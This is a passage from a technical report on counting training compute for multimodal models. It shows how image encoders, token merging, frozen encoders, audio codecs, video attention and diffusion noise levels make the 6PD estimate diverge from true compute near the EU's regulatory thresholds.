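As in the earlier example of merged patches, the encoder's parameters count for every patch and the language model's only for the merged tokens:

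training compute ≈ 6 × (encoder parameters × encoder positions + language-model parameters × language-model tokens).

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use the same sum for models with an encoder, and plain 6ND for models without one. (Their list of definitions swaps the labels for encoder parameters and encoder tokens, but the product is the same.)

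For one 448 × 448 picture in a model the size of InternVL 1.5, with both networks in training, the sum is

- encoder: 6 × 6 × 10^9 × 1,024 ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP
- language model: 6 × 20 × 10^9 × 256 ≈ 3.1 × 10^13 FLOP
- total: 6.8 × 10^13 FLOP.

The encoder has less than a quarter of the parameters but accounts for more than half of the compute. A developer that multiplied all 26 billion parameters by the 256 merged tokens would get only 4.0 × 10^13 FLOP.

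The size of this error depends on three quantities. Let E be the encoder's parameters, L the language model's parameters and m the merge factor. If the language model receives T image tokens, the encoder has processed mT positions. The true compute is then 6 × (E × mT + L × T), whereas 6PD gives 6 × (E + L) × T. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 6 and the T:

true compute ÷ 6PD figure = (mE + L)/(E + L).

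With E = 6 billion, L = 20 billion and m = 4, the ratio is 44/26, or 1.69. With an encoder of 0.4 billion and a language model of 400 billion, it is 401.6/400.4, or about 1.003. The ratio cannot exceed m, and comes close to it only when the encoder is much larger than the language model.

Models from 2025 cover most of this range. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) list the exact sizes of that family's encoders and language models, which they trained together. The encoder they call 6B has 5.5 billion parameters, partly because the developers of InternVL 1.5 had removed its last three layers. With 5.5 billion instead of 6 billion, the ratio for InternVL 1.5 is 1.65. *Watching Itself Watch* (2026) gives sizes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder with the SigLIP 2 design and 2 × 2 merging. The table assumes that this encoder has 0.4 billion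 parameters, which Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, describe as representative of recent advanced models.

| Model | Encoder (billions) | Language model, active (billions) | True compute ÷ 6PD figure, image tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.82 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 5.5 | 22 | 1.60 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.5 | 32.8 | 1.43 |
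| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 | 6.5 | 1.28 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | about 0.4 | 22 | 1.05 |

The ratio depends on the size of the encoder relative to the language model, so the smallest model has the largest ratio. Qwen3-VL-235B is a mixture of experts with 22 billion active parameters, so its ratio is 1.05, whereas a dense language model of 235 billion parameters with the same encoder would have a ratio of about 1.005.

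These ratios apply to image tokens alone, but training data also contains text, which skips the encoder. If image tokens are a share s of the tokens the language model processes, the ratio becomes (smE + L)/(E + L). With a merge factor of 4, the errors cancel when s is 25%. Below that share, 6PD overestimates compute because it counts the encoder's parameters for text, which they never process. For a model with InternVL 1.5's parameter counts, the ratio is 1.23 when half the tokens are image tokens, and it passes 1.3, the limit of the Commission's margin, at about 58%.

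Wang and colleagues used about 2.5 times as much multimodal data as pure text. If these amounts were measured in tokens, image tokens were at most 71% of the total, and the ratio for their largest model was at most 1.37. The ratio was probably lower, since the multimodal data also includes text.

**Attention in the encoder.** Like 6PD, the sum above omits attention, but this can matter more for images than for text. *VisPCO* (2026), a paper on removing image tokens to save computation, gives the forward pass in each layer as 2N²D operations for computing the attention scores and another 2N²D for applying them, where N is the number of positions and D is the layer's width. Training triples these figures. An encoder of the kind that Chen, Ni and colleagues use has 27 layers, each 1,152 numbers wide. Attention adds about 16% to such an encoder's other computation at 1,024 positions and about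 64% at 4,096, because the encoder is narrow and every patch attends to every other.

Chen, Ni and colleagues show that leaving the encoder out of the compute count can also change a scientific result. They trained language models with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters, each with an encoder of about 400 million parameters, and measured how the best model size grows with the compute budget. When they counted only the language model's operations, the best model for a ten times larger budget used about 2.9 times as much compute per token. When they included the encoder, it used only 1.9 times as much. The difference was large because, in the smallest model, the encoder performs over 20 times as many operations on an image as the language model does. Their main conclusion, that models without an encoder benefit more from being larger, held under both methods.

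### Frozen encoders

Many developers use an existing encoder and leave its parameters unchanged while training the language model. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduced a widely used encoder, reports that freezing the encoder has essentially no effect on quality. Freezing a network reduces the number of operations by an amount that depends on the network's place in the model.

Freezing a parameter removes the two operations that would update it. It also removes the two that pass the error signal to the layer below, unless a lower layer is being trained.

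| Part of the model | Prediction | Own adjustment | Signal for layers below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Frozen, with trained layers below | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Frozen, with nothing trained below | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A frozen image encoder normally takes two operations, because only the picture lies below it. A frozen language model takes four when the developer trains the encoder, because the error signal has to travel back through the language model to reach the encoder. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in an earlier update of their encoder, when they attached it to a language model of 34 billion parameters and trained only the encoder and the projector.

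Erben and colleagues give only the figure of four. Their formula for a model with frozen parameters is (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D. If the encoder of 6 billion parameters is frozen and the language model of 20 billion is in training, one 448 × 448 picture takes

2 × 6 × 10^9 × 1,024 + 6 × 20 × 10^9 × 256 ≈ 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP.

With the 256 merged tokens as D, their formula gives 3.7 × 10^13, which is 14% too low. Counting four operations for the encoder at all 1,024 positions gives 5.5 × 10^13, which is 29% too high. Two errors partly offset each other in the first calculation, because the formula counts twice the encoder's actual operations per position but only a quarter of the positions.

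Freezing the image encoder can make plain 6PD correct for image tokens. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the encoder produces 729 outputs per tile, and the software merges them by a factor of 3 into 243 tokens. The developers trained only the projector and the language model, so the encoder used two operations per parameter for each output, or six per merged token. With a larger merge factor, 6PD undercounts the encoder's work. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one frozen encoder of about 400 million parameters, shared by models of 4, 12 and 27 billion. Its merge factor is 16, so the true compute on image tokens is about 1.4 times the 6PD figure for the smallest model and about 1.07 times for the largest.

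A frozen encoder is an exception to the rule that a second pass over the data takes as much computation as the first. Its parameters don't change, so it produces the same output for the same picture every time, and the software can store and reuse that output. Four passes then need one encoder computation per picture instead of four. The software can't reuse stored output if the developer alters each picture at random before use, as Wang and colleagues did with JPEG compression.

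The rules that Erben and colleagues propose also conflict when a developer stores an encoder's outputs. They normally exclude data preprocessing, and their test for ambiguous cases leaves out computation that neither updates the model nor depends on its current state. A developer that runs a frozen encoder before training could therefore call this preprocessing and count nothing, while one that runs the same encoder during training would apply the formula and count four operations per parameter. The Commission's wider definition covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so it seems to include the encoder's work in both cases.

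**Earlier training of the encoder.** Training a frozen encoder also took compute, which *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) estimates for SigLIP 2. The encoder and its companion text network have about 400 million parameters each. For each example, the encoder processes 256 image tokens and the text network processes 64 text tokens, which takes about 7.7 × 10^11 FLOP in training. Over 40 billion examples, the total is at least 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is 0.3% of the European threshold for systemic risk but about 30% of the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, so the encoder's training matters mainly for small models.

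In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) propose adding up the compute used in all stages that produce the final model, except instruction tuning, and call the total "lifetime compute". They then tested whether training the encoder separately is a good use of compute. With a total budget of about 10^22 FLOP, using up to 15% of it to train the encoder first gave about the same results as training the encoder from scratch with the language model. Using 60% made results clearly worse.

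They note that Kimi K3's encoder was already trained from scratch alongside the language model. If other developers do the same instead of starting from a publicly released encoder, encoder training will become part of their own runs. Their reported compute could then rise without any change in the models' abilities, especially if the rules exempt open resources, as Casper and colleagues propose.

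### Reductions that save computation and reductions that hide it

A developer can reduce the number of image tokens in several ways, which save very different amounts of compute. The table compares them for the 448 × 448 image, assuming that a 6-billion-parameter encoder and a 20-billion-parameter language model are both being trained.

| Change | Encoder positions | Language-model tokens | 6PD figure (FLOP) | True compute (FLOP) |
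|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 256 | 4.0 × 10^13 | 6.8 × 10^13 |
| Halve the width and height | 256 | 64 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Drop half the patches before the encoder | 512 | 128 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 3.4 × 10^13 |
| Drop half the tokens after the encoder | 1,024 | 128 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| Merge by 16 instead of 4 | 1,024 | 64 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^13 |

Lowering the resolution and merging more heavily both produce 64 tokens and the same 6PD figure, but heavier merging takes 2.6 times as much computation. Lowering the resolution or using fewer patches reduces computation in both the encoder and the language model. Merging after the encoder reduces it only in the language model, but 6PD falls as though the encoder's computation had also fallen.

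InternVL3.5-Flash, a faster version of InternVL3.5, uses this kind of merging. It represents each tile with 256 or 64 tokens, depending on how much detail the tile contains, but the encoder processes 1,024 positions in either case. Wang and colleagues report that Flash halves the number of image tokens with almost no loss of performance. In the largest model, the encoder and the active part of the language model use equal amounts of computation on a 256-token tile. Halving the number of image tokens when training this model would therefore save only a quarter of the computation on images.

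If image patches are merged before any large network processes them, the token count leaves out no work, even when many patches become one token. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, and Chen, Ni and colleagues explain that it merges blocks of 3 × 3 patches before passing them to the language model. Each token covers 48 × 48 pixels, and no large network has processed the nine patches separately. Estimating how much work is missing from a token count therefore requires both the merge factor and the size of the network that ran before the merge.

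Some methods remove image tokens partway through the language model. Ignoring attention, a 40-layer model that drops half of its image tokens after layer 10 saves half the compute on image tokens in the remaining 30 layers, or 37.5% of the total across all 40. Counting only the tokens that reach the last layer would give a saving of 50%.

Resolution can also change between training stages. Brown and colleagues first trained their models on images of 224 × 224 pixels, which took 256 tokens each. For instruction tuning, they used images of 448 × 448 pixels, which took 1,024 tokens each, because reading text and charts requires fine detail. A developer who changes resolution between stages needs separate totals for each stage, since no single number of tokens per image is correct for both.

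### Packing pictures of different shapes

Resizing every picture to one shape distorts some of them, and adding a blank border instead creates padding. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced NaViT, an encoder that avoids both problems by packing patches from pictures of different sizes and shapes into one sequence. This made training considerably more efficient, for the same reason that packing helps with short texts. Qwen2.5-VL uses this approach, so its token count for each picture depends on the picture's size.

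*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a document-reading model that takes the alternative approach. Two of the model's settings add a border to make each page square, so the share of useful tokens is the page's shorter side divided by its longer side. On the paper's test documents, an average of 182 out of 256 tokens covered the page, and the other 29% were padding. This exceeds the 23% that the Commission's margin can cover, and a developer that multiplies pages by 256 would count the padding without noticing. Wei and colleagues chose not to process whole pictures in the NaViT style because large ones need a lot of memory and very long sequences.

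### Pictures as vocabulary

Some models represent images, like text, as discrete tokens. A separate image tokenizer replaces each region of a picture with the closest entry in a fixed list, and the language model's vocabulary includes these entries alongside words. *Viper-F1* (2025) uses a language model of this kind, called Liquid.

For the language model, 6PD works as it does for text if D includes the image tokens. The image tokenizer is usually frozen, so it uses two operations per parameter for each position it processes and needs to run only once per image. Its compute should be a small share of the total if the language model is large.

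A model that can generate images learns to predict image tokens, so the loss can include them. Image tokens usually aren't included in the loss for models with an ordinary encoder. Wang and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Chen, Ni and colleagues compute the loss on text alone. If D counted only the tokens included in the loss, it would omit every image in these three projects, even though the language model processed the image tokens in full. Chen, Ni and colleagues state that they count image positions excluded from the loss in both D and their compute figures.

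Removing the encoder would simplify the accounting, but it isn't clear that most developers will do so. Shukor and colleagues found that models without an encoder did about as well at equal compute. Chen, Ni and colleagues found that these models did worse on images at every budget they tested, but predict that they will catch up at around 10^22 FLOP. Brown and colleagues found a lasting gap, and suggest that Shukor and colleagues may have trained their encoders with too low a learning rate and hidden the difference by averaging text into their measure.

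In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, parameters used only for images worked just as well in the early layers of the language model as in a separate encoder. Placing them in the language model would require another adjustment to the compute estimate, because text tokens skip them. Suppose a language model has 1.7 billion parameters that process every token and another 0.4 billion that process only image tokens, which make up 30% of the total. Multiplying all 2.1 billion parameters by the total number of tokens would overstate the compute by about 15%.

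### Text stored as pictures

DeepSeek-OCR represents a page of text as an image, which can take fewer tokens than a text tokenizer would use. In tests on pages of 900 to 1,000 text tokens, it recovered 96.8% of the text from 100 image tokens.

The page takes less computation in this form, though the saving is smaller than the token count suggests. At the resolution that gives 100 tokens, the page has 1,600 patches. The first part of the encoder, with 80 million parameters, processes all of them. The software then merges them by a factor of 16, and a second part with 300 million parameters processes the 100 merged tokens before the language model, which has 570 million active parameters. In the main training stage, the developers froze the first part and trained the rest:

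- first part: 2 × 80 × 10^6 × 1,600 ≈ 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP
- second part: 6 × 300 × 10^6 × 100 = 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP
- language model: 6 × 570 × 10^6 × 100 ≈ 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP

The total is 7.8 × 10^11 FLOP, compared with 3.4 × 10^12 if the same language model processed 1,000 text tokens. The token count falls by a factor of 10, but the computation falls by a factor of only 4.4. If the language model had 100 billion parameters, the encoder's share of the computation would be negligible, and the total would also fall almost tenfold.

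The comparison assumes that the picture replaces the text. When DeepSeek-OCR is trained to read a page, the sequence contains both the picture and the words the model must produce, so training on the page takes more computation than training on the words alone.

Wei and colleagues also report training speeds that fit this pattern. The same chips processed 90 billion tokens of pure text a day but 70 billion of multimodal data, so each multimodal token took about 29% longer. The encoder's extra work is a likely cause, though the chips may also have run less efficiently.

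If developers adopted this method widely, token counts would no longer indicate how much text a model had seen. But an image token is not a reliable substitute for ten text tokens. In a test with only four pages, accuracy fell to 59% at nearly 20 text tokens per image token. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) scrambled the sentences and words so that the model couldn't guess them from context, and its accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%. The model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens. Converting token counts at a fixed rate of ten to one would therefore overstate what the model takes in from the page. The conversion would also have no bearing on the number of operations performed.

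### Text models that merge bytes

Merging also occurs in models that read only text. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no ordinary tokenizer and instead reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte. A small network processes every byte and merges the bytes into groups called patches. A large network processes the patches, and a second small network turns its results back into bytes.

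The model starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, so a predictable phrase may form one long patch. Patches average 4.5 bytes in one version and about 6 in another. In the main comparison, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the two byte-level versions were trained on 4.5 trillion and 6 trillion bytes. All three runs used the same compute.

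If D counted bytes, 6PD would give 2.2 × 10^23 and 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the two byte-level models, above the Commission's 10^23 criterion. The ordinary model comes to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below it. Counting bytes overstates compute because most of the parameters never process individual bytes. Patches are a much better choice for D, since both byte-level models processed about 1 trillion of them. Like merged image tokens, they still give a slightly low figure, because the small networks run on every byte. Pagnoni and colleagues avoid both errors by calculating each part's operations at its own rate and adding them up. When they increased the total size 20-fold, from 400 million to 8 billion parameters, the small networks only about doubled in size, so the error from counting patches shrinks in larger models.

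The sum leaves out the separate model that determines where patches begin. That model has 100 million parameters, and running it once over 4.5 trillion bytes takes about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 2% of the main run's compute, not including the compute used to train it.

Padding can also differ between the parts. Pagnoni and colleagues packed the patches so that the large network had no padding, but they padded the byte sequences to 12,000 positions in runs where the average was about 8,000. Roughly a third of the positions in the small networks were padding, so applying that share to the whole model would greatly overstate the wasted compute.

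In some designs, the merge factor for images isn't fixed in advance. *ConceptMoE* (2026) merges neighbouring tokens inside the language model and keeps the overall merge factor at 2, but the model learns where to merge. When trained on text and pictures, it learned to merge image tokens more and text tokens less. A developer of such a model can't calculate the compute from the dataset and a constant, and would have to record how many positions each part of the model processed during training.

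## Audio and video

Sound and video have no natural unit like a word, so developers have to choose how often to sample them. Software then usually compresses the samples in several steps before a large network processes them. A developer could report the token count after any of these steps, and the counts can differ by a factor of eight or more.

### One second of sound

Many models that take in speech use an encoder based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time:

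1. The software measures the strength of different pitches 100 times a second, which gives 3,000 frames.
2. Two small layers combine neighbouring frames. As *Distil-Whisper* (2023) explains, this typically halves the length, here to 1,500 positions.
3. The encoder's main layers process all 1,500 positions.
4. Developers who attach the encoder to a language model often average neighbouring outputs. Averaging them in pairs leaves 750 tokens.

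Almost none of the model's parameters process the 3,000 frames separately. A compute estimate therefore multiplies the encoder's parameters by the 1,500 positions and the language model's parameters by the 750 tokens, as in the encoder formula for images.

The encoder usually has little effect on the total because it is small. *TEMPO* (2026) describes an audio model, Audio Flamingo 3, with a frozen Whisper encoder of about 0.6 billion parameters and a language model of about 7 billion. If the language model is being trained and receives 30 seconds of sound as 750 tokens, the encoder uses about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP and the language model about 3.2 × 10^13. Multiplying all 7.6 billion parameters by 750 tokens and by six overestimates the total by only 3%. Using the 3,000 frames instead of the 750 tokens would give about four times the correct total.

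Whisper's encoder takes 30 seconds of audio, so the software pads shorter recordings with silence. A 6-second recording therefore takes up the same 1,500 encoder positions as a 30-second one, and 80% of them are padding.

Models that also produce sound often use a codec, a program that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. *Moshi* (2024) introduced a codec called Mimi along with Moshi, a model for spoken conversation. Mimi reduces each second of sound from 24,000 measurements to 12.5 frames. It describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 2,048. One code mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other seven capture how it sounds.

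| Unit | Per second of speech | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper frames | 100 | 360 billion |
| Whisper encoder positions | 50 | 180 billion |
| Whisper outputs averaged in pairs | 25 | 90 billion |
| Mimi codes | 100 | 360 billion |
| Mimi frames | 12.5 | 45 billion |
| Text tokens in an English transcript | 3–4 | 11–14 billion |

### Codes and positions

Moshi's large network, which has 7 billion parameters, processes all eight of Mimi's codes for a frame at a single position. The software looks up a list of numbers for each code and adds the lists together. A much smaller network then predicts the next frame's codes one by one. A million hours of sound contains 360 billion codes but takes up only 45 billion positions in the large network.

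Judging by its dimensions, the small network uses roughly 0.1 billion parameters for each code. (It has separate weights for each of the eight codes, so its total size is larger, but a code goes through only one set.) One pass over a million hours takes approximately

- large network: 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 45 × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP
- small network: 6 × 0.1 × 10^9 × 360 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP
- total: 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

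Calculating compute from 7 billion parameters and all 360 billion codes would give 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about seven times too much. Using the 45 billion positions instead and ignoring the small network would give about 10% too little.

The way tokens are counted determines whether the reported compute for Moshi's main audio stage exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. The stage had a million steps, half of them on text alone. Each audio batch held 16 hours of sound, so the model processed about 8 million hours, slightly more than one pass over a collection of 7 million. Those hours contained 360 billion positions, and the text steps added 600 billion tokens. The stage took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but a developer that counted every code as a token for the large network would report 1.5 × 10^23. Moshi as a whole exceeds the criterion on either count,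 because the large network had already trained on 2.1 trillion text tokens, which took another 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Adding a second speaker doubles the number of audio codes but not the number of positions. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapts Moshi to Hindi and describes 17 parallel streams at each step: one for text, eight for the model's voice and eight for the user's. The large network still processes 12.5 positions a second, for 200 audio codes.

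Moshi predicts the text of its own speech alongside the audio. Text needs fewer tokens than audio, so padding tokens fill the gaps in the text stream, making up about 65% of it in English conversation. They should count toward D because each one shares its position with real audio codes, so removing it would save no computation in the large network. The model also learns to predict the padding tokens, though they have reduced weight in the loss.

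Other developers use the same codec but pass all 100 codes through the whole model. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, placed the codes in a single sequence, mixed with text, and trained ordinary language models on it. With 7 billion parameters, such a model would need 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on a million hours of audio, about seven times as much as Moshi's design. An outsider who knows the codec and the number of hours can't calculate the compute without also knowing how the model arranges the codes.

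### Hours, tokens and compute in recent speech models

Manakul and colleagues disclose enough to check their token count. Their largest model, SODA-4B, trained on about 305,000 hours of English speech. At 100 codes per second, that is about 110 billion codes, and the transcripts add a few billion text tokens. They report around 125 billion tokens for the speech and its transcripts, close to this estimate. Training processed 500 billion tokens in total, 5% of them ordinary web text, and took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

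These figures support two defensible counts of distinct tokens. The software prepared every recording in two forms, one with the sound before the transcript and one with the transcript first. Manakul and colleagues describe the run as about four passes, which treats the two forms as the same 125 billion tokens. A developer could instead count 250 billion distinct tokens and describe the run as about two passes. A compute estimate based on distinct tokens would be a quarter of the true figure under the first count and half under the second, while the number of tokens processed would be 500 billion under both.

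One of their experiments held compute fixed and varied the number of codes per frame. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Including any repeats, 30 billion tokens represent about 670,000 hours of sound at one code per frame and about 83,000 hours at eight. The model with one code did better on tests of language, and the model with eight did better on tests of how speech sounds. Measured in hours of audio, the one-code run would look eight times as large, although both took the same compute.

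Giving audio tokens less weight than text tokens, on the grounds that each carries less information, would have the same problems as giving repeated text less weight. Manakul and colleagues did find some support for the premise. As the compute budget grew, the optimal amount of data grew faster than the optimal model size, which they attribute to the low information content of audio codes.

Hours of audio predict compute poorly, as Apple's SpeLangy model shows. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with more than 10 million hours of raw audio, over 30 times as much as SODA-4B used. They trained SpeLangy for 200,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences with 16,384 tokens each, for a total of 1.68 trillion tokens, only 3.4 times as many as SODA-4B processed.

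Part of the explanation is that text alone made up 60% of the training mixture. For the rest, the software alternated between segments of a recording, taking one as audio and the next as its transcript, so about half of the segments never entered the model as sound. Udandarao and colleagues also filtered the raw audio and added millions of hours of synthetic speech.

| Model | Hours of audio collected | Tokens or positions processed | Compute from 6PD |
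|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, main audio stage | 7 million | 960 billion | 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| SpeLangy | over 10 million, before filtering | 1.68 trillion | 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| SODA-4B | about 305,000 | 500 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The figure for SpeLangy uses all 3.8 billion of its parameters. Udandarao and colleagues say this total covers a frozen speech tokenizer and a language model, which they built from one with about 3 billion parameters. The tokenizer's parameters shouldn't be multiplied by text tokens, so if they make up the remaining 0.8 billion or so, the language model's share is closer to 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

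They also tested leaving audio tokens out of the loss, as developers often do for models that take in audio but don't generate it. Average accuracy on spoken questions rose from 42.4% to 51.8%. Counting only the tokens included in the loss would exclude all audio from the better-performing version.

### Video as input

A model usually receives video as a selection of still frames. The number of tokens depends on how many frames the software samples per second and how many tokens it uses for each. The software often limits each frame to far fewer tokens than it would use for the same picture as a photograph.

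For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per video frame by default and 280 at high resolution. A still image takes 1,120 tokens by default, 16 times as many as a video frame. Sound takes 25 tokens per second at every setting.

A second page, Google's *Understand and count tokens*, gives different rates of 263 tokens per second of video and 32 per second of audio, which may be left over from earlier models. The same page also gives video rates of about 100 tokens per second by default and 300 at high resolution. The newer budgets fit these later figures, since they give 95 and 305 tokens per second, including sound, at one frame a second.

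| Rate | Tokens for one hour of video |
|---|---|
| 70 per frame plus 25 for sound | 342,000 |
| 263 per second | 947,000 |
| 280 per frame plus 25 for sound | 1.1 million |

These are rates for using Gemini, and Google doesn't state that it used them in training. Developers can train a model on several frame rates and resolutions so that users can later choose between them. Google also offers an "agentic" mode in which the model loads only the frames, sound or transcript it needs, which uses up to 88% fewer tokens for long videos. That saving comes from how the model searches a video when answering a question, and has no obvious counterpart in ordinary training. Someone who estimated Gemini's training tokens from hours of video and the published rates could be wrong by a factor of three just by assuming the wrong resolution.

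Other software samples video much more densely. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video generators, had a model judge five-second videos at four frames a second. Each video used about 9,000 visual tokens, or 1,800 per second of video, compared with 70 at Gemini's default setting.

Software can also use fewer tokens for some frames than for others. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on a family of open video generators, describes a separate model that captions training videos. This model samples three frames a second, up to a limit of 129 frames, or 43 seconds. It keeps every fourth frame in full detail and averages the encoder's output for each of the others. A 43-second video therefore has 33 full frames and 96 averaged ones. If a full frame takes 144 tokens, the number the report gives for one tile of a still image, and an averaged frame takes one, the video takes 4,848 tokens, compared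 with 18,576 if all its frames were full. The encoder still processes all 129 frames. Because of the frame limit, an hour-long video would take no more tokens than a 43-second one.

### Generated video

Most video generators compress in time as well as in space. Wan's software turns a five-second clip of 81 frames, each 480 × 832 pixels, into tokens as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each direction of the picture. It keeps the first frame separate and combines the other 80 in groups of four, which leaves 1 + 20 = 21 compressed frames.
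2. Each compressed frame has 480/8 × 832/8 = 60 × 104 positions.
3. The software groups these in blocks of 2 × 2, which leaves 30 × 52 = 1,560.
4. The clip therefore has 21 × 1,560 = 32,760 positions in the large network.

This matches the formula in *Wan*, where the sequence length is (1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16 for a clip of 1 + T frames, each H pixels high and W wide. The clip has 131,040 positions before the 2 × 2 grouping, and using that number as D would overstate the large network's parameter compute by a factor of four. After grouping, the clip still has about 6,500 tokens per second of video, more than 90 times Gemini's default rate for pictures, because the model has to generate every detail instead of recognising what is there.

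At 1,280 × 720 pixels, the same formula gives 75,600 positions. A description such as "720p" is too loose to reproduce a token count exactly. *CustomX* (2025) gives about 85,800 tokens for a 96-frame clip at 720p, whereas Wan's formula gives 90,000 for 97 frames at the full 1,280 × 720. A slightly smaller picture in *CustomX* would explain the difference.

**Attention.** Even with the right D, 6PD can greatly underestimate the compute for video because it omits attention compute, which is large for long sequences. In Wan, every position attends to every other, so attention takes 12 × s² × h operations per layer for a sequence of s positions and a layer h numbers wide. The table applies this formula to a model with 14 billion parameters, the size of the largest Wan model, assuming 40 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide.

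| Input | Positions | 6PD (FLOP) | Attention (FLOP) | Total ÷ 6PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 256 × 256 | 256 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.01 |
| Clip, 81 frames, 480 × 832 | 32,760 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1.96 |
| Clip, 81 frames, 720 × 1,280 | 75,600 | 6.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 3.2 |

For both clips, the error is far outside the Commission's 30% margin. Under the same assumptions, attention accounts for 97% of the operations at a million positions. This is in line with Wan's report, according to which attention can take up to 95% of training time at that length. The Commission recommends 6PD only for some language models, and these figures are a good reason not to extend it to video.

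The mixture of training stages therefore affects compute even when the number of tokens is the same. Wan's developers began with small images and moved on to five-second clips at increasing resolution. They describe the data as billions of images and videos, or "O(1) trillions of tokens", meaning in the low trillions. For 14 billion parameters, 6PD gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for one trillion tokens, just below the Commission's criterion, and 1.7 × 10^23 for two trillion, above it. If all one trillion tokens came from the largest clips, attention would raise the one-trillion estimate to 2.7 × 10^23. It is also unclear whether the reported total includes repeats.

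### What counts as an example for a diffusion model

Wan is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture or video. At each training step, the software takes a compressed clip, chooses a noise level at random and mixes in that much noise:

noisy clip = t × clean clip + (1 − t) × noise,

where t is a number between 0 and 1. The model then predicts the difference between the clean clip and the noise, and the size of its error is the loss. When the same clip comes up again, the software draws new noise and a new value of t.

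"Training example" could therefore mean either the clip or one noisy version of it. The choice matters because the European Commission describes compute as combining a model's parameters with its number of training examples. A model that revisits a clip 20 times has used one example if clips are counted, and 20 if noisy versions are counted. Under the second definition, it could be said never to have repeated an example, since the noise is different each time. As with repeated text, the compute calculation should use 20.

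Counting every generation step would also overstate the number of training tokens. To generate a video, the finished model starts from pure noise and improves it over around 50 steps. In training, the model normally uses one noise level each time it trains on a clip, so multiplying by 50 would be wrong. If the software trained on four noisy copies of a clip in the same step, each copy would count once.

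Suppose a developer trains the 14-billion-parameter model above on a million clips of 32,760 tokens, and visits each clip 20 times.

| What the developer counts | D | 6PD |
|---|---|---|
| Each clip once | 33 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Each visit | 655 billion | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Each visit times 50 generation steps | 33 trillion | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Counting each visit gives the right D, but the resulting compute estimate still leaves out attention. Including it raises the total to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, above the criterion for general-purpose models.

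Small audio generators are also commonly trained for many passes over their data. *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports 1,000 passes over a collection of clips, in batches of 2,048 ten-second clips.

Even the number of clips processed, counting repeats, is a poor measure of compute when clips differ in size. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) lists the training stages of another video generator. The last two stages each ran for 13,000 steps on 192 chips, but the higher-resolution stage took four times as many chip-days, even though it used half as many distinct clips (5 million instead of 10 million).

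### Encoding clips in advance

Wan's video encoder and text encoder are frozen, but the software runs them during training. The large network accounts for more than 85% of the computation, leaving less than 15% for the encoders. A developer can instead encode each clip once and store the outputs, as with frozen image encoders. If training used each clip 20 times, this would reduce encoding from 15% of the computation to under 1%.

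Multiplying the operations in each training step by the number of steps misses this one-off work, which happens before the first step. The omission is small when the developer uses each stored clip many times, but a developer that makes only one pass saves nothing by storing the results and could leave out as much as 15%. The same applies to audio codes. Manakul and colleagues published their recordings as codes, so another developer could train on them without running the codec.

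The frozen-encoder formula from the previous section, two operations per parameter per position, also fails for convolutional encoders such as Wan's. Convolutions apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, sometimes at every pixel. Wan's encoder has only 127 million parameters, including the part that turns compressed clips back into video. Multiplying them by two and by 32,760 positions gives 8.3 × 10^12 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the large network's compute for the clip. The real share could be many times higher, because the early layers apply their weights to far more than 32,760 positions. A developer has to calculate each layer's operations separately or measure them.

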